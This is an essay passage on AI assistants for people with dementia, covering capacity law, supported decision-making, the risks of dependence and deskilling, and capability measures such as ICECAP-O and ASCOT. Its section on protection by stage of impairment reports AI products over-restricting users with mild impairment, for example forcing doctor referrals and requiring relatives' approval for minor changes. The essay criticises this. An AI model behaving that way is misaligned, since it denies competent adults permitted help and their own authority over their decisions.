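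An assistant should treat each serious decision separately. A single "dementia mode" would break with this approach by applying one judgement to every decision at every hour of the day. The assistant could explain the choice in short sentences or pictures, try again in the morning if the user is tired, and record what helped. It shouldn't make the formal finding about the user's capacity to decide, because a user who fails to understand may have been given a poor explanation, and the assistant is badly placed to notice that its own explanation was poor.

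### Supported decision-making and its critics

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further than the English law. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others "in all aspects of life", and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. This is the basis of supported decision-making, in which helpers enable a person to understand, decide and communicate, but the person makes the decision.

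The committee that monitors the convention published its interpretation, *General Comment No. 1*, in 2014. It distinguishes legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, the skill at making decisions, which varies between people. A person should never lose legal capacity because they lack decision-making skill. The committee therefore tells states to abolish systems in which one person makes decisions for another based on best interests, not merely to add support alongside them. If helpers can't discover what a person wants after significant efforts, they should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences.

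The committee has a serious argument about equality. Many people without disabilities marry badly or gamble away their wages, and nobody tests whether they can weigh information. Under the English test, only people with an impaired mind or brain can lose the right to make a decision. Critics answer that some people can't decide even with excellent support, and that a ban on substitute decisions would leave them unprotected. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, a group of mental health specialists led by Melvyn Freeman argued that the committee's reading of the convention threatened other rights, including the right to health. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions with appropriate safeguards.

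English law and the committee are closer than they sound. When a man is unconscious, acting on the best interpretation of his wishes is much the same as using substituted judgement. Their real disagreement is about people who are awake and objecting. English law sometimes allows a carer to act against what such a person says, in that person's best interests, while the committee would allow only what a carer could do to anybody else.

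An assistant can follow the committee's rule and still intervene in some emergencies, because some interference is acceptable with anybody. A passer-by may pull any stranger back from a broken bridge, whether or not the stranger has a disability. Similarly, an assistant could call for help whenever a user is about to come to serious harm and seems not to realise it. This leaves a smaller group of lasting restrictions, such as control of a person's bank account for years, which need a legal process and a human decision-maker. An assistant should carry them out only after somebody with authority has imposed them.

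Helpers can also steer the decisions they support, so Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. When an assistant helps a user decide whether to sell a house, for example, a friend or an independent advocate should hear the user's answer too.

### The dignity of risk

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, coined the term "dignity of risk" for what they lose through constant protection. Other adults take chances every day, and he thought it demeaning to deny some people the same experience. People also learn from small failures, and many worthwhile activities can't be made completely safe.

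Suppose a man with early dementia has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost each time he goes for a walk, and he goes 200 times a year. His chance of getting lost at least once in the year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If that figure alarms his daughter and she stops the walks, he loses all 200 to avoid something that probably would not have happened, and might have ended with a neighbour bringing him back. A phone that guides him home would reduce the risk and let him keep walking.

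The idea covers only risks that people choose, so a company can't use it to excuse an assistant that gives bad directions. It also doesn't cover risks to other people. If a woman often leaves the gas on in a block of flats, her neighbours have a claim too, and protecting them isn't paternalism.

### Protection at different stages of impairment

Many AI products for people with cognitive impairment already restrict their users. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how this works for 45 older people, 22 with mild, 12 with moderate and 11 with severe impairment. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on doctors or relatives to describe the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment. The products included medical question-and-answer tools, health apps, memory training and companion chatbots, and they shaped users' behaviour in five ways.

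| What the systems did | Why people valued it | What some users objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Limited their answers, for example by listing possible causes of dizziness and recommending a doctor | Fewer confident mistakes | A man who wanted a general idea was always told to see a doctor |
| Required another person's approval | Somebody was accountable | A man couldn't change a reminder without a second person's face scan |
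| Asked questions before giving an answer | Users kept using their memory | The questions went on when users were tired |
| Interrupted long conversations | Chatting might otherwise displace friends and family | The AI was more convenient to talk to than other people |
| Gave warnings about recording and other risks, with settings that relatives could control | More privacy and oversight | A man didn't understand the warning and felt uneasy |

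Almost all the people with mild impairment reported conflicts with these protections. One man, told to consult his family about things he could decide himself, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman said the features meant to make the products accessible had become barriers, because they added steps and involved other people in tasks she used to manage alone.

Such objections were almost absent from the accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues conclude that the protections supported this group while restricting people with milder impairment. The evidence that they supported people with severe impairment is weaker, because it comes from carers, who also had their own reasons to like a product that was predictable and easy to oversee, whereas people with mild impairment spoke for themselves. The study also compared different people at one time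 rather than following anyone's opinion as their condition progressed.

Meng and colleagues do not treat the silence as approval. People with more severe impairment used the products less and asked less of them. Their carers often pressed the buttons for them, and doctors checked the advice before patients received it. Some may have been unable to recognise a restriction or object to it, while others may have been content. One man with moderate impairment said that he would once have been angry about such limited answers, but that they now suited him because he could feel himself slowing down. His account shows that less information can help a person, and that the person can recognise this themselves.

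The finding means that developers can't rely on complaints to measure how often an assistant restricts users without justification. The number of complaints depends both on how many restrictions are unjustified and on how likely users are to object to them. For example, if users with mild impairment face 100 unjustified restrictions in a month and object to 40% of them, they make 40 complaints. If users with severe impairment face 200 and object to 5%, they make 10 complaints, a quarter as many, despite facing twice as many unjustified restrictions.

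A complaint is still good evidence that something is wrong, but its absence shows very little. This matters for the study's recommendation that systems adjust their restrictions by watching for signs such as frustration and slow responses. A system that relaxed its restrictions only when users protested would be strictest with those least able to protest. The study also suggests relaxing oversight for users who consistently show sound judgement on minor decisions. That would make freedom depend on choosing sensibly, whereas English law also protects unwise choices.

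A safer practice is to give every restriction an end date and renew it only if somebody can show that it is still necessary. Developers can also ask people at the mild stage which restrictions they would resent later, and have someone outside the household look for nonverbal objections, such as repeatedly taking off a bracelet.

### When relatives watch

Relatives often want an assistant to report to them. Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany about three devices, which they explained with short comic strips. One was a bracelet that shows a carer where the wearer is. Most participants liked it overall because it could let the wearer go shopping or walking alone. But many rejected permanent tracking, and the two groups tended to disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety.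 Some carers would have given up the other person's privacy, while some people with dementia would have accepted being less safe to keep it.

One man with dementia expected that if someone's family had told him not to go to the lake and he kept going, a tracking bracelet would let them know every time, and they would reproach him for it. The wearer would be as free to walk to the lake as before, but each visit would lead to an argument. An assistant that counts only the options a person has would miss this harm.

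A camera that detects negative emotions and alerts a carer was much less popular. Some interviewees hoped it would prevent quarrels, but many feared that carers would use it to suppress justified anger. The third device was a system that helps people dress in the right order. For some people, a machine may be less intrusive than a human helper. One carer thought a man would take instructions from a clothes hanger more readily than from the person looking after him, because he would soon feel patronised if someone laid out his clothes.

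Nearly all the interviewees with dementia were at an early stage, and they were judging imaginary situations. Many didn't want the devices now but could imagine using them if their condition got worse. Designers could therefore agree the terms with each user early on. The assistant might first try to guide a lost user home itself, and share their location only if they asked for help or stopped answering. It could also keep a list, visible to the user, of who had viewed their location and when. Relatives would get most of the safety benefit without a record of the user's every trip.

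### From explanation to intervention

People with dementia often refuse help, and care staff need to know how hard they may press. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, sets out eight methods in order of increasing pressure: information adapted to the person, rephrasing the question, rational persuasion, nudging, incentives, appeals to a doctor's authority, deception and coercion. The default is to accept the refusal. He would allow less pressure for assistive devices than for food, washing or medicine, because devices are usually useful but not essential to health. They may also be used to save money on staff.

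Nordgren's order is sensible on the whole, but rephrasing is more forceful than he suggests. He counts "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" as putting no pressure on the person, but someone who can't remember whether they liked it will probably agree. He also doubts that anyone could justify hiding a tracker in a person's clothes, since a carer or relative could go with them instead. But families often want a tracker because nobody is available to do that.

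An assistant needs a shorter list than a nurse does. It shouldn't deceive users, because they rely on it to tell them what is true, and it shouldn't claim a doctor's authority for its own advice. Incentives are also suspect when a company that profits from the user's agreement is offering them. That leaves the following steps, shown here for a woman with moderate dementia who puts a coat over her nightdress at three o'clock on a January morning and says she is going to work at the school from which she retired decades ago:

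1. Explain. The assistant tells her that it is the middle of the night, that it is freezing outside and that the school is closed.
2. Ask what she wants. She may be worried about her pupils, or may just be hungry and awake.
3. Suggest something else, once. It could offer to talk her through making a hot drink, or to play the radio until it gets light.
4. Offer a person. It asks whether she would like to speak to her daughter or the night carer.
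5. Delay, if a delay is harmless and easy to undo. This suits a payment better than a door, which she might need in a fire.
6. Alert someone, and tell her so. If she goes out, the assistant calls the person who has agreed to respond at night and shares her location.
7. Call the emergency services if nobody responds and she is in danger.

The assistant should move to the next step only if the previous one has failed or there is no time for it. It should take either of the last two steps only if she also faces a serious danger that she doesn't seem to understand. If she were going out at noon in a warm coat, the assistant would stop after offering directions. It should also tell whoever plans her care what happened. If she gets up for work every night, more to do during the day or a different sleeping tablet may help her more than a better alarm would.

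## Reliance on the assistant and the loss of ability

An assistant can leave its user worse off without overriding any of the user's choices. If it pays the bills, answers the letters and plans the meals for long enough, the user may become unable to do these things without it.

### Skill, habit and authority

A person who relies heavily on an assistant can lose skills, the habit of deciding, or authority over decisions. Someone who loses a skill can no longer do a task, such as following a recipe, as well without help. Someone who loses the habit of deciding could still make a choice but has stopped doing so, and asks the assistant what to have for dinner without thinking about what they would like. Someone who loses authority no longer has the final say, even if they are still able to decide.

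A person can lose skill, habit or authority without losing the other two. A man with motor neurone disease who dictates his letters has lost the skill of writing by hand, but he still decides what to say and nobody can overrule him. A retired teacher who lets her assistant choose her clothes, her books and her replies to friends could make these choices herself again tomorrow, but she has got out of the habit. Someone can also lose authority while keeping the skill and habit of deciding. One 70-year-old with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that his system had said he shouldn't decide alone and should show its answer to his daughter, who then told him what to do.

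The losses can also make each other worse. A person who rarely makes decisions gets worse at making them, and a relative who notices a few poor ones may then start deciding for them. In the same interviews, a doctor described choosing options for a man who didn't understand them and then telling him what to do next.

Designers need a different remedy for each loss. Practice may slow the loss of a skill. An assistant can protect the habit of deciding by asking what the user thinks before suggesting anything. Neither would have helped the 70-year-old, who needed a product that let him act on its answer himself.

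Human helpers can lose ability too. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (Peng, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 16 peer specialists, who use their own experience of mental illness or addiction to support others, and 10 people who use such services. Participants worried that a language model recommending resources would erode the specialists' skills over time and weaken the authority that comes from lived experience. They were discussing a proposed system, so their fears don't show that anyone had lost a skill. But if specialists did lose skills, dependent users might not get the help they need from them when the software fails.

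### Is a capability held through an assistant the user's own?

A woman who can make tea only while a voice prompts her can still have the capability to make tea, because Nussbaum's combined capabilities include outside conditions. Everybody relies on some of these. A commuter can get to work only because somebody drives the train, and we still attribute the capability to the commuter.

It matters which capability the help provides. If an assistant orders the woman's dinner, she can eat well but not cook, whereas if it prompts her while she cooks, she can do both.

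Whether the capability is hers then depends on how far she controls the help and how long it will last. Three kinds of help differ a good deal in these respects:

| | Reading glasses | A human carer | A subscription assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can take the help away** | Hardly anyone, once she owns them | The carer or the carer's employer | The maker, the bank that declines her card, or another firm whose service the assistant needs |
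| **How it tends to fail** | They break, or her eyes change | Illness, holidays, resignation | Suddenly, and often for every user at once |
| **What can replace it** | A spare pair | Another carer, who has to get to know her | Another product, which may lack her records and routines |
| **What power it gives others** | Almost none | The carer can neglect or bully her | The maker can change the price, the terms or what the assistant will do |

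Dependence on a device is not objectionable in itself. Many people can't drive or read without glasses, but few would say these abilities aren't their own. A carer is less predictable than a pair of glasses but can notice that something is wrong and improvise. A subscription assistant may have as much information about the user as a carer does, but without any personal tie that would keep it available when the payments stop.

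An assistant can also fail because of a dispute that doesn't involve its user. Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. If a shop blocked the assistant that a blind man uses for his shopping, he could suddenly lose access to that shop, even though neither he nor the assistant's maker had changed anything.

### Secure functionings

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff thinks Sen's notion of capability doesn't account enough for risk. In *Disability Among Equals* (2004), he proposes that a good society should offer people "genuine opportunities for secure functionings". An opportunity is genuine if it is reasonable to expect the person to take the steps it requires, given the burden those steps would place on them and others. A functioning is secure if the person doesn't face exceptional risks to it. Wolff and de-Shalit later made risk and insecurity central to a general account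 of disadvantage.

Wolff borrows Sen's example of poor people who gather wild honey in the Sundarbans, a forest in India and Bangladesh where tigers kill fifty or more of them a year. The survivors are disadvantaged too, because they live with fear, can't plan ahead and spend effort on precautions. Wolff thinks even a gatherer who never learns about the tigers and lives to old age is disadvantaged, though he concedes that it is hard to find arguments for or against this.

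A capability is secure if a person keeps it when one helper, product or payment fails. An assistant can create all three kinds of risk that Wolff distinguishes.

The simplest kind of risk is to a single functioning. When Microsoft moved from DOS to Windows, many visually impaired people who relied on screen readers could no longer work until compatible readers came out. Wolff points out that they had been vulnerable before the change, perhaps without noticing. More recently, Second Sight's retinal implants gave more than 350 blind people some artificial vision. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that the company had stopped supporting the implants after running into financial trouble, so patients could no longer count on repairs.

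Relying on one assistant for several functionings also means that they can all fail together. Suppose a woman relies on a pill box with an alarm, a neighbour who helps with money and a telephone with large buttons. If each fails on 1% of days, independently of the others, all three fail together on one day in a million. If a single assistant does all three jobs and fails on 1% of days, she has none of them for three or four days a year. Each kind of help fails as often as before, but now when the pill reminder fails, she also can't phone someone to ask about her tablets.

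Securing one functioning can endanger another. Wolff mentions that people who accept a carer's help with daily routines face a risk of abuse. Similarly, a man who lets an assistant cook for him so that he can eat safely may lose the ability to cook.

A neighbour with a key, a printed card beside the kettle or a second product may give a user as much security as the user's own skill. When a company withdraws a product, the user needs a genuine alternative. A month's notice might be enough for a healthy man to resume managing his own bank account, but a woman with dementia can't reasonably be expected to relearn cooking in that time. The company would have to help arrange a replacement and hand over her routines in a form that another product can use.

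### When dependence becomes domination

Dependence can be wrong for reasons other than risk. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. They call this condition domination. Their sense of the word is broader than London and Heidari's, which doesn't cover power that nobody uses.

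*Freedom Agency and Information Technology* compares a woman who needs someone else's approval to vote with a wheelchair user whose polling place has stairs and no ramp. The woman is dominated even if the approval always comes. Nobody has that power over the wheelchair user, who can't get in. An assistant could help the wheelchair user obtain and complete a postal vote. But if the assistant were the wheelchair user's only means of voting, and its maker could switch it off at will, the wheelchair user would depend on the maker's permission to vote.

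Several writers apply the republican idea to technology. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, including some that seem innocent. The Ethics Centre's *We are turning into subscription slaves* compares subscribers to slaves, whose choices all depend on an owner's permission. The comparison is exaggerated for a music service, which a listener can cancel and replace, but it is closer to the truth for someone whose assistant holds the only usable record of their medicines.

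Taken literally, the republican view would condemn nearly all care. A daughter who cooks for her mother could stop tomorrow without asking anybody, and her mother can't solve this by becoming independent. A more useful standard would add accountability to Goodin's conditions for exploitation. Dependence would be objectionable only if the user needs the help for a basic capability and has no practical way to leave, while the provider can withdraw or change the help at will and answers to nobody. Under this standard, a person can be completely dependent without being dominated. Someone who lives on a state pension may have no other income, but the law fixes the amount and a tribunal can hear complaints. A contract with a long notice period and an outside body to appeal to could protect the user of an assistant in a similar way.

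Being insecure is also different from being dominated. A power cut may leave a user helpless without anyone dominating her. A devoted son who holds the only administrator password for his mother's assistant may never use it against her, so her risk is low, but she still depends on his goodwill.

### How help hides a falling skill

An assistant can help by scaffolding, where the user still does part of the task, or by substitution, where the assistant does the task for the user. Both can produce the same result, such as a cup of tea. Under London and Heidari's model, a user would have the same options in December as in January if the assistant made up for any ability the user had lost in between. The loss would become visible only when the assistant failed.

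An illustration with invented numbers shows how large it could be. A user's skill starts at 60, on a scale from 0 to 100. It falls by 2 points a month because of illness, and practice restores 1.5 points multiplied by a, the share of the task that the user does. After t months the skill is

S(t) = 60 − (2 − 1.5a) × t

The user needs a skill of 40 to manage alone during an outage.

| Share the user does | Change per month | Skill after 12 months | Months until it reaches 40 |
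|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full substitution) | −2.0 | 36 | 10 |
| 50% | −1.25 | 45 | 16 |
| 80% | −0.8 | 50.4 | 25 |
| 100% | −0.5 | 54 | 40 |

If the assistant breaks down after a year, the user who has done 80% of the task can cope, unlike the one who has done none of it. Until then, both have had their tea every day, so their families would have had no reason to suspect a difference. An assessor who lowered the minimum to match each user's present skill would hide it too.

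To have a skill level of 40 after one year, the user needs to do only about 22% of the task, but to have it after two years, they need to do 78%. A designer who plans only for the first year could therefore ask the user to do too little.

An assistant's effect on a user's abilities should be measured against what the user would have done without it. If a man had already given up cooking, an assistant that cooks for him doesn't speed up the loss of his cooking skills, but one that got him to do half the work would slow it.

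The formula also treats every part of a task as equally good practice, which is probably wrong. When Carole Greig made tea with the CrossSense glasses, she did the pouring and the voice told her the order of the steps. Pouring would keep her hands in practice, but people with dementia are more likely to lose the order. An assistant could ask users what comes next before telling them. One man in Meng and colleagues' study had forgotten where he had put his medicine. The system asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he slowly remembered. Such questions exercise the failing ability, though the interviews can't show whether they help it last longer.

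### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence that AI assistance can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

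The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed in how often they had sedation. The later group also included more men, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. The average number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. The editorial *Long-term learning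 and not deskilling* interprets different data as a sign that doctors learn from the software.

Doctors generally do better with the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital that looked only at assisted examinations could therefore record an improvement while its doctors' unaided skill declined.

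These doctors were healthy experts, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about people with dementia. The finding is still relevant to designers of assistants because the doctors kept doing nearly all of the work, while the software only pointed things out. If it did reduce their skill, the likely reason is that they searched less actively. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when such software was on. Keeping users busy may therefore not preserve a skill if the assistant does the noticing.

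### Students with AI tutors

Trials with students can assign groups at random, but they measure how people learn a skill, not how they lose one. In autumn 2025, in a trial that included 2,379 students, the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI study assistant to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report that among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence.

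This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and that about 40% of those used it only once. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Chance differences between the instructors, or changes in how they taught, are more plausible explanations.

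The trial also can't compare scaffolding with substitution. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

Other trials had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the tools improved students' learning without changing their engagement or satisfaction. Fischer, Rau and Rilke's *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) reports an experiment with 334 students in which access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than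 those who first had to read on their own, which counts against a rule that people should always try unaided before they get help.

These trials suggest that the effect of AI on learning depends heavily on how the AI is designed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a general-purpose AI improved students' work while they had it but harmed their later performance without it. Safeguards in a purpose-built tutor may reduce that harm. The effects probably run in the same direction for dependent users who are learning something new, such as a bus route, but their sizes don't carry over, because a student has years to benefit from practice, while dementia erodes a person's abilities even as they practise.

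### Trials with disabled and older people

Evidence from disabled and older users is more relevant but covers narrower questions. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor available to 6,000 American schoolchildren, and reports that it seemed to reach some pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But pupils were not randomly assigned to use it that much, and the keener ones might have scored higher anyway.

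The GREAT trial, a British study that didn't involve AI (Clare et al., 2019), offers some evidence that people with early-stage dementia can improve at chosen tasks. Its 475 participants either received their usual treatment alone or also worked with a therapist on their own everyday goals. Those who had the therapy reported more progress towards their goals after three and nine months, but participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. The therapy didn't improve broader measures such as quality of life. An assistant that tried to do the same would probably have to work on a few tasks the user cares about, since practice at one may not help with another.

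### Decisions people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, comes closer to showing whether people stop deciding for themselves, which colonoscopies and exams do not measure. It used an AI classifier to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In a validation test, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

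The study looked for conversations in which a user handed over decisions or actions that reflect their values. Severe cases, in which the user did this across many areas of life, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked the assistant to script whole romantic exchanges, including when to send each message. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, such as a user who regretted a message and wrote "it wasn't me". The true number may well be higher, since people who regret a message don't always tell the assistant.

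The study also rated how far users relied on the assistant. In severe cases, people asked whether to shower or eat first, and one example phrase was "my brain cannot hold structure alone". Harmful patterns were more common in conversations with more reliance, but the study treats reliance as a risk factor, not a harm. That is the right approach for dependent users, because a woman with a brain injury who asks what to do first may be using the assistant as her therapist recommended.

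Because the study analysed each conversation separately, it can't show that anyone's habit of deciding for themselves weakened over time. It found harmful patterns more often in feedback from late 2025 than from late 2024, but the kinds of users who send feedback may have changed. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that the potential for harm varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Writing to a user's friends therefore requires more care from an assistant than reading out recipes.

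The study doesn't count every lost skill as a loss of power, and gives the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The example is convincing as long as the GPS works or the person has a backup. On Wolff's view, a sailor with one receiver and no other way to find the shore is worse off than one who also has a chart and can read it.

### The case for handing tasks over

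Practice can be a burden on the user. A 60-year-old man with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that his system kept asking questions when he was already tired. He wanted to chat with AI and get information like anyone else, and said, "This kind of care makes me suffocate." Someone with only two good hours a day might reasonably prefer to spend them with friends rather than on practice.

Practice also can't stop a progressive disease. In the illustration, even the user who does the whole task eventually falls to 40. If the illness took away 4 points a month instead of 2, doing 80% of the task would delay the fall to 40 from five months to about seven, which may not be worth the effort.

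Many disabled people also reject the assumption that doing something unaided is better. The independent living movement, which disabled activists in the United States began building in the 1960s and 1970s, understands independence as control over one's life and the help one gets. A woman who could dress herself in two hours might employ someone to dress her in fifteen minutes, giving up the practice so that she has time for a job. An assistant trained to discourage dependency in all its users could get in her way.

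Wolff adds that society can deal with a disability by changing a person's surroundings instead of the person. This often helps other people too and avoids singling anyone out. A cooker that switches itself off, for example, reduces the skill a person needs to be safe. If this lowered the requirement in the illustration from 40 to 30, the user who does none of the task would take 15 months instead of 10 to lose the ability to cope with an outage.

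These are good reasons not to force practice on anyone, but they apply much more to skill than to authority over one's own life. The woman who employs someone to dress her decides when they come and what she wears, and she can dismiss them. Her case doesn't support a product that lets her son approve her clothes. The habit of deciding is harder to judge, because a person may sensibly delegate hundreds of small choices and then start delegating larger ones without noticing.

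An assistant should therefore ask the user which tasks they want to keep doing, and help them do those tasks themselves. If losing a skill would put the user in danger during an outage and there is no backup, the assistant should also recommend some practice, though the user may refuse. It can do everything else for them. A woman with early dementia might want to go on making tea for visitors but have no interest in her gas bill. The assistant could prompt her as she makes the tea, pay the bill, and make sure her daughter also knows how to pay it.

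## Measuring what a user is able to do and be

A family can count the cups of tea a woman makes with prompts from her AI assistant, but not the things she could have done that week and chose not to do. If she never went to her daughter's for lunch, she may have been free to go and preferred to stay home, or she may have had no way of getting there.

The obvious way to find out what a user is able to do is to ask her. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that capability questionnaires use phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have" so that people report their options. But a person with dementia may have forgotten that somebody offers her a lift, or may describe what she did yesterday instead of what she could do. Relatives can answer for her, but they also see what she does more easily than what she could do.

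### Scoring capability with ICECAP-O

ICECAP-O is a short questionnaire for people aged 65 and over. It has five questions with four possible answers each, from no capability (level 1) to full capability (level 4). Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, list the value of every answer:

| Attribute | What the person rates | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
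|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Love and friendship | −0.0128 | 0.1340 | 0.2325 | 0.2535 |
| Security | Thinking about the future without concern | 0.0321 | 0.0661 | 0.1071 | 0.1788 |
| Role | Doing things that make them feel valued | 0.0151 | 0.1296 | 0.1793 | 0.1923 |
| Enjoyment | Enjoyment and pleasure | 0.0168 | 0.1185 | 0.1643 | 0.1660 |
| Control | Being independent | −0.0512 | 0.1076 | 0.1848 | 0.2094 |

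A person's score is the sum of their five values. It runs from 0, for the lowest answer to every question, to 1 for the highest. The values come from interviews in which people aged 65 and over looked at descriptions of possible lives and picked the best and worst feature of each.

Most of the value comes from the lower steps. Going from no independence to independence in a few things adds 0.159, while going from independence in many things to complete independence adds only 0.025. This fits a theory that gives priority to minimum levels. But the score has no threshold, so a lot of friendship can make up for having no independence, which Nussbaum would not accept.

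Suppose the woman who turns down Sunday lunch answers at level 2 on everything except enjoyment, where she is at level 3:

0.1340 + 0.0661 + 0.1296 + 0.1643 + 0.1076 = 0.6016

An assistant then makes the bus journey manageable, and she moves up to level 3 on attachment and control:

0.2325 + 0.0661 + 0.1296 + 0.1643 + 0.1848 = 0.7773

She has gained about 0.18. If she understood the questions, the gain is the same whether she goes to lunch every week or usually stays home, because she is rating what she can have.

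### When contentment rises and capability falls

Suppose a man in early decline can do many things for himself but worries about the future and gets little pleasure from his days. His family buys an assistant that takes over his money, post and plans, and keeps him entertained. He worries less, enjoys himself more and says he is happier, but he can no longer do anything for himself.

The published values give a clear loss. In *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2020) estimated another set of values, which gives the opposite result. They surveyed 516 people in the UK aged 70 and over, and estimated how strongly each ICECAP-O answer was associated with satisfaction with life. The table shows their values using the same numbering of levels.

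| Attribute | Before | After | Change on the published values | Change on the life-satisfaction values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 2 | 3 | +0.041 | +0.095 |
| Role | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoyment | 2 | 3 | +0.046 | +0.102 |
| Control | 3 | 1 | −0.236 | −0.165 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.149** | **+0.032** |

The gain of 0.032 is small compared with the uncertainty. Few people in the survey had no independence at all, and the standard error for that answer alone is about twice the gain. Still, a developer using the life-satisfaction values could report that the assistant had not harmed the man.

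Himmler and colleagues reasonably argue that people who live with a loss know more about it than people who imagine it. But under their approach, control counts only to the extent that losing it makes people dissatisfied, so anyone who accepts Sen's argument from adaptation should prefer the published values.

ICECAP-O is also vulnerable to adaptation, because several of its answers refer to what the person wants. The top answer on attachment is having all the love and friendship "that I want". Suppose the woman's assistant does nothing about the bus but becomes such good company that she stops missing her daughter. She could then honestly move from level 2 to level 4 on attachment, and her score would rise by 0.12 even though she has no new options. The control question is less vulnerable, because it asks how independent a person can be without mentioning how independent they want to be.

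### ASCOT and life without the service

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a family of questionnaires about parts of life that care services can affect. *Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies* (Rand, Smith and colleagues, 2025) lists eight: control over daily life, occupation, social participation, personal safety, food and drink, personal cleanliness and comfort, the comfort and cleanliness of the home, and dignity. The dignity questions separate how people feel about needing help from how they feel about the way others give it, and only the second counts towards the score. An assistant would therefore lower the score if it made its user feel like a nuisance, but not if the user merely disliked needing help.

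Each area has four levels: ideal, no unmet needs, some unmet needs and high unmet needs. The scorer adds up the values of the answers to get a weighted total W and converts it:

score = 0.203 × W − 0.466

The result lies between −0.17 and 1. Zero stands for a life that members of the public valued the same as being dead.

In the interview version, people describe their life as it is and as they would expect it to be if the service stopped and nothing took its place. The difference between the two is the service's "gain". *Day centres for older people* used it to judge what attending a day centre did for people. Gain suits an assistant well because it distinguishes between two users who both score 0.75 if one would score 0.70 without the assistant and the other 0.30.

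The gain can be badly misleading if the assistant itself has weakened the user's skills. Here are invented scores for one user:

| | With the assistant | If it stopped | ASCOT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one month | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| After one year | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

After a year she is worse off both with the assistant and without it, yet the measured gain from having it has more than doubled. Suppose illness alone would have brought her score to 0.55. Compared with that, the assistant raises her score by 0.15 while it works and lowers it by 0.20 when it fails. Researchers can't get the 0.55 by interviewing her, because she can't know how she would have fared if she had never had the assistant, so they need a comparison group to estimate it.

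ASCOT is also only partly a measure of capability. According to *Quality of life in a broader perspective*, the idea of capability came later in its development. In the version for relatives and care staff, the answers on occupation still mix what the person can do with what the person does. The top two describe a person who "is able to" spend time on things they value, while the bottom two describe the person's actual activities. A man who could go to his club but prefers to doze in the garden might fit either a top or a bottom answer.

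### Can people with dementia answer these questions?

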